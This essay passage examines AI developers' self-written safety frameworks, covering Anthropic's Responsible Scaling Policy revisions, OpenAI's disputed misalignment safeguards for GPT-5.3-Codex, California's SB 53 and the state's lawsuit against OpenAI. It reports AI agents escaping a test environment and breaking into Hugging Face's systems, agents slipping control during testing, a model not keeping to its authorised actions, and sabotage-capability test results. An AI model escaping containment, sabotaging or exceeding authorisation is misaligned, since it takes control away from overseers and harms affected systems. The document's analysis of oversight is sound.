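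For models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two lists are similar. Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs and continual testing for ways around them. It expects this to meet the industry standard too, but does not guarantee it.

The lists differ where the stakes are highest. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, any leading developer should be able to make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-resourced states, can use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. That probably means security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan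 is to carry out ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and report on all of this. This work should bring the company closer to the level of safety it recommends, but Anthropic could complete all of it and still be unable to make the argument it expects of leading developers.

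The policy now relies heavily on two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways past a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence of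 reaching it, but Anthropic also wrote the comparison that showed it had succeeded.

Risk Reports assess the danger from Anthropic's models every three to six months and are supposed to explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must also describe how its risks and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The *Risk Report* of August 2026 presents its argument about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as numbered claims, so that critics can challenge a particular step. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions and has committed to having at least one disinterested outside expert review those on highly capable models.

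Anthropic still commits unilaterally to the ASL-3 protections, the reports, the Roadmap and some external review. It no longer commits to stop training or releasing models if their overall risk is too high. After readers raised the point, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as it would be without a policy.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

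Karnofsky says the policy was always open to revision. Every version included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and he regarded the first version as a draft to improve on. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. This is reasonable, but someone has to decide whether the reasons are bad, and for this policy the company makes that decision.

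Karnofsky also argues that a rigid commitment can force its author to do the wrong thing. The old policy implied that models at the next thresholds would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. RAND's researchers had written that the highest level of security was not currently possible. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

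He also did not expect a pause to prompt governments to act. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convincingly show that it is high, as happened after the release of Claude Opus 4. A company that stopped work in that zone might seem to be raising a false alarm. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recommended an escape clause under which a company that kept scaling because of its rivals would have to declare that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, now thinks the clause was written with too much confidence in how much tests would reveal.

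Karnofsky's third argument, about interpretation, is the most revealing because it counts against his employer. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

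This pressure may have affected one decision in Anthropic's log. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic dealt with the doubt partly by writing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one that crossing the threshold would have required. That was cautious, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a company with no stake in the result would have made the same determination.

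This is Locke's worry about partial judges, from someone who had been close to the judging. By itself, however, it is not a reason to prefer Karnofsky's solution. If a heavy penalty tempts a company to misread its test results, one can reduce the penalty or have somebody else interpret the results. Version 3.0 mostly reduced the penalty, with a smaller step towards outside interpretation through external review.

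Finally, Karnofsky argues that the promise was probably empty anyway, because he does not believe that any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy of this kind. If he is right, a company does little harm by saying so openly, and it accurately warns regulators that they can't leave the problem to the companies.

### How the old policy changed Anthropic's behaviour

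The Responsible Scaling Policy could have influenced Anthropic even if it would not have stopped the company. The best evidence that it did is Karnofsky's account of the company's defences against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic made its models harder to exploit for chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something very like the policy.

Researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers then had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that sell Claude on their own platforms to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and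 their own views about what was dangerous. A published goal that the company's leaders supported gave them a reason to cooperate, and anyone who put that goal at risk could expect objections.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says staff who later considered weakening a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change, but they had to think about how they would justify it.

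The policy had mixed results on security. It led to more investment and a strong focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which makes a huge file slow to copy. Karnofsky considers these limits a fairly good bet, but he worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about which insiders the standard covered, so they worked towards different targets.

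This is one man's account, and he was defending a revision he had led. It is more credible because he also reports failures and says he is unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth all the effort. He thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it, and much less because of the threat of a pause. If he is right, the Roadmap could work nearly as well as the old commitments. He admits that this is an open question and that people inside Anthropic have argued about it.

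His own account gives a reason for doubt. He says the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and that the more distant ASL-4 goals produced little urgency because nobody could see how to reach them. A company that sets goals by what it can achieve will presumably make good progress, but the goals may fall well short of what the danger requires.

### What the critics say Anthropic gave up

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case against the revision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026). He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but insists that it broke them. He argues that people had relied on those promises when they made important decisions, and that breaking them, even for good reasons, makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments in future.

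The charge depends on whether the earlier versions were promises. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic openly reserved the right to change them. But a company can reserve that right in the text and still encourage people to believe that it won't use it, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic gave roughly that impression. A promise addressed to the whole world has no clear recipient, but reliance helps show who can complain if it is broken. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the commitment to pause, for example, would have a better complaint than an ordinary reader of its website.

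In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the new policy as a plan of action and writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". He argues that everything depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and much of the policy asks for a "strong argument" without defining in advance what counts as one. He overstates this a little, since anyone can check whether a Risk Report has appeared, and he himself lists the reports, the Roadmap and several points at which senior people can veto a big advance as soft commitments that matter. But these mostly require Anthropic to publish, consult and explain. Karnofsky agrees that the text doesn't require the reports or the Roadmap to be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' documents and put pressure on the worst.

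Mowshowitz also cites a test from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. By this test, Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead of its rivals. The argument against unilateral restraint is weakest when a company is ahead, because it can slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

Williams and Freund reach a more mixed verdict. They doubted that the old commitment would have held, so they consider its loss less serious than it looks. They still object that Anthropic evaluates its own work. Version 3.0 gives outsiders much more to read about the company's reasoning, but the company still decides whether that reasoning is good enough.

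### Who approves changes and who interprets the text

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also committed to publishing each new version before it took effect. These were procedural limits of the kind Hart described, and they prevented an executive from changing the policy alone. They did not require a delay between publication and effect, or the consent of anyone outside the company's own structure.

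The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of Anthropic's staff whose job is to make the policy work. Under version 2.2, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models, overseeing compliance, receiving reports of breaches, telling the board about serious ones, and making judgment calls about how to interpret and apply the policy. Anthropic therefore openly gave one of its own employees the power to interpret the policy. Two of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Kaplan, have held the post. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3 as similar to the earlier ones.

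In practice, people below the officer did much of the interpretation. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, was asked by teams across the company what they had to do to satisfy the ASL-3 commitments. He later led the rewriting of the policy. This helped because he knew from experience which provisions worked badly, but it also meant that if he found a rule burdensome to interpret, he was well placed to have it changed. Since February 2026, employees have had an informal way to ask whether something might violate the policy, as well as wider channels for reporting violations.

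The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing in this structure to an external interpreter. It is separate from the shareholders and elects directors. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed it to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. The power to approve reviewers guards against Anthropic choosing lenient ones, but the Trust can only approve or reject those Anthropic selects. None of these powers lets it rule on what the policy means, and the reviewers' conclusions do not bind the company.

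Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's close reading of it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the Trust has limited independence, because the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share and can overrule the Trust together with the employees. The Trust would gain control once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz regards it as a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety. If the Trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, the founders could prevail with the support of the employees, and both groups are likely to own a great deal of Anthropic stock.

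### A threshold crossed, in a prospectus

Anthropic also announced in the prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met "if we determine" one of two things. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration, meaning that the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

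Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. To double that rate, a company would have to achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Anthropic's baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

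Anthropic had already clarified the wording in version 3.1. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that this did not significantly change the policy. The first meaning is harder to satisfy, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

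Zinner reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Because 1.97 is so close to two, the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

Anthropic then changed its account within about two weeks. In the original prospectus, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amendment of 2 November, it disclosed that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold,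 based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and too little published evidence about the forecasts for readers to check them.

This episode gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that a company will find it easier to be honest when the consequences are lighter. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that unmistakably crossed it. But there are other possible explanations. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and Anthropic was interpreting its policy in a prospectus, which it could not quietly revise and which investors could sue over if it was misleading.

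Critics had also complained about these lighter consequences. The higher threshold for AI research in version 2.2 also concerned dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky wrote that declaring it crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. The thresholds differ because the old one concerned what a model could do, while the new determination rests partly on expectations. Still, Anthropic had removed the commitment less than nine months before it announced something close to the event that would have triggered it. In November it said it was "evaluating the implications". On the eve of the listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary on a Swedish news site.

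Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained rivals (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, 2026). It also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Yet Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

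At the end of November, Anthropic did slow down somewhat. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejected a general pause in AI development but announced voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter post on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0", lists two of them: a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in the main training run of its next model. Anthropic took these steps after giving up its commitment to pause, so a company may hold back without a rule that requires it. But Anthropic also chose how long to wait. Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, and Anthropic could not shorten that wait by revising its policy.

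## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and California law: a company reads its own wording

Anthropic rewrote its policy and explained why, but OpenAI's best-known dispute over its safety framework concerned a passage it had not changed. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework appeared to require, and said it had meant the passage more narrowly. California had just begun to require large AI companies to follow their frameworks, so a court might have to decide what such a document means.

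### The clause on misalignment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version then in force, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

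In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. For such models, a table in the framework describes the risks in one column and lists OpenAI's four responses in the next. OpenAI will tighten security, guard against misuse by outside users, support better cyberdefence, and require safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping human control and doing severe harm by itself. They apply to use inside the company because a model that is good at hacking could attack the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor its AI.

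The risks column has two paragraphs. The first is about attackers who use the model to launch more attacks. The second is about models that could get past OpenAI's own controls, and it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its public summary of the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that this classification activated the associated safeguards. But it admitted that it monitored internal use asynchronously, checking the model's actions after they happened. Such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for a report on internal safeguards.

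In a note in the same section, OpenAI explained why it thought it had not broken its rule. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for internal use of every High model. It had intended to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

### Two readings of one table

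OpenAI's reading relies on the purpose of the safeguards. The company generally identifies the ways a harm could happen and chooses safeguards for each. In this table, only the second paragraph on risks is about a model escaping control, and that danger depends on long-range autonomy. If a model cannot pursue a plan for long without help, elaborate defences against its plans are of little use. OpenAI had also classed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and said it would decide later how it should affect safeguards for internal use.

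The critics rely on the list of requirements, which does not mention autonomy. The list does limit two requirements to certain kinds of deployment. OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy in the same way.

Another entry in the framework, on long-range autonomy, complicates the argument. In it, OpenAI said it would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model was High in any tracked area. Depending on how it is read, that requirement could cover every model with High biological capability, including ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, or only models that also have long-range autonomy. So the critics cannot make their case just by combining every sentence that mentions misalignment.

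Their reading of the cybersecurity requirements is still the more natural one, partly because the framework addresses OpenAI's point elsewhere. An appendix lists arguments the company can use to show that it has adequate protection against a misaligned model. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is test results. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement for a model without long-range autonomy by demonstrating that the model lacks it. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement does not apply until the company concludes that the model has long-range autonomy.

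This difference mattered because, according to the system card, OpenAI had neither robust evaluations nor a defined threshold for long-range autonomy. It had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. Under the critics' reading, weak tests were a reason to install the safeguards, but OpenAI treated the lack of evidence as a reason it did not need them.

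OpenAI was more cautious about hacking ability in the same document. It could not be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, and wrote that strong results on its three sets of tests were necessary but not sufficient. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that out. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to treat the model as having that ability too.

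An earlier revision had made this easier. In the framework's first version, autonomy was one of the main categories of danger. In April 2025, OpenAI split the category and moved long-range autonomy to the research list, saying the threat was not yet well enough understood. Mowshowitz strongly objected at the time, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly and should stay among the main categories. Ten months later, whether safeguards were mandatory depended on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had never set a threshold.

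### Whether the model could act alone

The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in 15 simulated networks where it had to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of them, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

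The model, however, solved none of the scenarios set by the security company Irregular, which required it to plan an attack in several stages, recover from errors and stay within constraints. OpenAI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones, since they lacked active defenders and much of the clutter of a network in daily use.

Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested whether the model would deceive or sabotage its developers. It found low rates of deceptive behaviour, but when told to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human specialists. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. Apollo's tasks were short, so they do not settle whether the model could keep up a secret campaign.

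The two definitions also overlap. One way for a model to be High in cybersecurity is to automate a whole operation against a defended target. Long-range autonomy means carrying out enough steps to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the first. It is hard to see how it could then be confident that the model lacked the second, since a model that needed a person to guide it through the operation would not be fully automating it.

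This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy or was dangerous to use inside OpenAI. The company believed that its monitoring showed a low tendency towards misalignment. It may have been right, but it could still have skipped a precaution that it had promised to take.

### The allegation and the people who judged it

The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies, accused OpenAI of breaking both its framework and California's new law, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led global rankings for completing tasks unaided. It also said that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

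OpenAI had plenty of time to do so. In the system card for a model released in November 2025, it predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold for cybersecurity. The next month it said that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on one hacking test had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months. Anyone preparing for the first High model would have needed to read the short list of safeguards for that level. OpenAI may have noticed the ambiguity late, but it announced its interpretation in the same document as the model.

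A company spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The spokesperson said that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process", that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the law, was not persuaded. After reading the documents, he wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

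The Safety Advisory Group is not an independent judge of such disputes. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can overrule the group. Hamilton expected judges in that position to please whoever reappointed them. Leadership also decides on proposed changes to the framework. The board is a real check because it can reverse a decision.

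Nolan also asked the California attorney general's office about the allegation. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders could therefore compare the rule with the system card and reach a fairly confident view, but could not get a ruling. In a later account for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher complains that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

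### Google and xAI

Gallagher reports similar disputes at two other companies. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said that Google had done additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the timing alone does not prove it.

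xAI's framework set an exact limit, ruling out deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. The score was clearly over the limit, but xAI could still argue about which models the limit covered.

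### When OpenAI did stop work

OpenAI's handling of its later model Astra is evidence that a framework can constrain the company that wrote it. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

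According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI made these expensive decisions because of a doubt, even though it was competing closely with other companies.

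The framework probably played a part. In it, OpenAI had promised extreme caution with models that had reached the Critical level or that it expected to do so. The company told Axios that it was pausing some work after assessing how capable Astra might be, which is roughly the sequence the framework describes. OpenAI also began monitoring all work in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and tests, with a security team that could interrupt risky activity. In February it could only review such activity afterwards.

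But OpenAI was also under other pressures to slow down. In July, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to this, but a company that had just caused such an incident had good reasons to do so even without a framework.

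The pause was also narrower than the framework's wording suggests. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI halted only some work. It could argue that it had not established that Astra was Critical, or that it had already specified the standards the continuing work had to meet. Because OpenAI writes those standards, it also has much control over how long any halt lasts.

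In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, so it was working out what a Critical model required when it might already have had one. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite or clarified the clause on misalignment as it promised in February.

The connection between the framework and a later decision is weaker. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The 2025 framework has no threshold for disobedience as such. OpenAI may have shelved the model because it judged its safeguards inadequate for a very capable model, which would be a reason under the framework, or simply because it did not want to sell an unreliable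 product.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report on how they assessed and reduced its catastrophic risks. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that they must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and the attorney general can ask a court for penalties.

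The law limits the company's power to interpret its framework. If the attorney general sues, a judge decides what the framework required, whatever the company says it intended. The judge would also look at the version in force when the company acted, so OpenAI's promise to write more clearly in future could not change what it had to do in February. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, a company under SB 53 can free itself from a rule only for future conduct, and it has to publish the change.

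Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can adopt whatever safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. The state does not specify in detail which dangers a company must test for, set an acceptable level of risk, or approve amendments. A company can remove a commitment it finds inconvenient, explain why, and comply fully with the weaker plan.

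Amendments in the legislature made the bill milder. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption could help a company that misdescribed its compliance because it sincerely misread its own framework, but it does not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework. Gallagher points out that $1 million per violation means little to OpenAI, which investors then valued at $730 billion.

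Another amendment removed the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Companies instead give summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The change is directly relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which concerned safeguards for internal use. The public learned about those safeguards only because OpenAI discussed the problem in a system card for a model it was also releasing.

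The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that the law is right to leave so much to the companies because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but she doubts that the only alternative is to let each company write its own. In financial reporting, an independent board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She argues that outside audits would not solve the problem without a similar arrangement, because if a company's framework is undemanding, an auditor can only confirm that the company has followed it.

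### A separate framework for the law

A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document the law makes it follow. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

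Anthropic describes its new compliance framework as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The policy still contained the commitment to pause then, but Anthropic dropped that commitment two months later. If SB 53 covered only the compliance framework, as Gallagher believes, the commitment was never legally enforceable, and Anthropic could remove it without California's permission or even the explanation that the statute requires for changes.

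Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill in September 2025, so it would be unfair to present the separate document as an attempt to defeat a law the company opposed. There is also an ordinary legal reason to keep the two documents apart, since a cautious lawyer would advise a company to set fewer ambitious safety goals if each one could lead to a penalty. But separating them means that the promises that would most restrain the company are the least likely to appear in the enforceable text.

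OpenAI made the same separation in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework remains its own account, stricter in parts, of how it manages the gravest risks. The difference is clearest for cyberattacks, where the legal document's top level has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold but lacks the instruction to halt development. OpenAI promises in the legal document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it decides what is acceptable. The document also omits the disputed requirement to have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

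The legal document sets some procedural limits. OpenAI must reassess the framework every year. It must present material changes to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publish its reasons within 30 days. But the committee and directors receive the changes "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval, and OpenAI's lawyers decide which updates are necessary.

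Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on its signatories but gives them less freedom to choose which risks to cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. The European code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it again, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The code also obliges OpenAI to update its risk report on a model if it has reason to think the original justification no longer holds. An outside code can therefore add a risk to a company's framework, even when the company still decides most of what it will do about that risk. CSIS's *Toward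 a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, found that American states had passed modest laws that mirror what companies already do, while stricter bills had failed.

Even these laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

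### California sues OpenAI

The dispute about misalignment safeguards returned after the July incident. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections for large-scale internal deployment, the same ones at issue in February. The agents in the incident were running on different, experimental models in a test, and it is debatable whether a test counts as "deployment", so we shouldn't conclude that OpenAI's reading of the clause caused the incident. But the clause was written for this kind of danger, in which AI systems with strong hacking skills get past the controls of the company that built them.

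On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state says OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state will have to prove these allegations.

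The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as one basis for a claim under that law. But the state does not need to show that a safety framework is legally binding to win.

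If OpenAI told the public that it took certain precautions and did not take them, the state can argue that the statement was deceptive even if the policy was voluntary. OpenAI's internal rules then serve as evidence of what it led people to believe. This gives a company's promises some legal force without any special AI law. However, it works best for definite promises, so lawyers who read this complaint may word the next framework more vaguely.

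The public nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's promises. The state argues that unsafe experiments endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet, and it wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger. OpenAI cannot defeat that claim by revising its framework or explaining what the framework meant, because the legislature wrote the rule and a judge will interpret it.

The judge will still need to know what happened inside the company, and OpenAI has most of that information. The attorney general says the company answered his subpoenas with already public material, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. In February the Midas Project had to base its case on what OpenAI chose to publish in a system card. The state can ask the court to make OpenAI produce the rest.

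## English kings and their judges, 1215 to 1714

OpenAI cannot dismiss the judge who hears California's case against it, but English kings chose and paid their judges and, until the early eighteenth century, could usually dismiss them. Over five centuries, the kings' subjects tried to hold the Crown to its laws and debts through a committee of barons, stubborn judges, Parliament's control of taxation, and finally legal protection for judges against dismissal.

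### A committee to enforce Magna Carta

King John accepted Magna Carta in June 1215 to end a rebellion by his barons. In the first clause, he granted liberties to the free men of his kingdom "for ourselves and our heirs in perpetuity" (Magna Carta Project translation). The barons did not trust him to keep his word, so they added a clause, now numbered 61, to enforce the rest.

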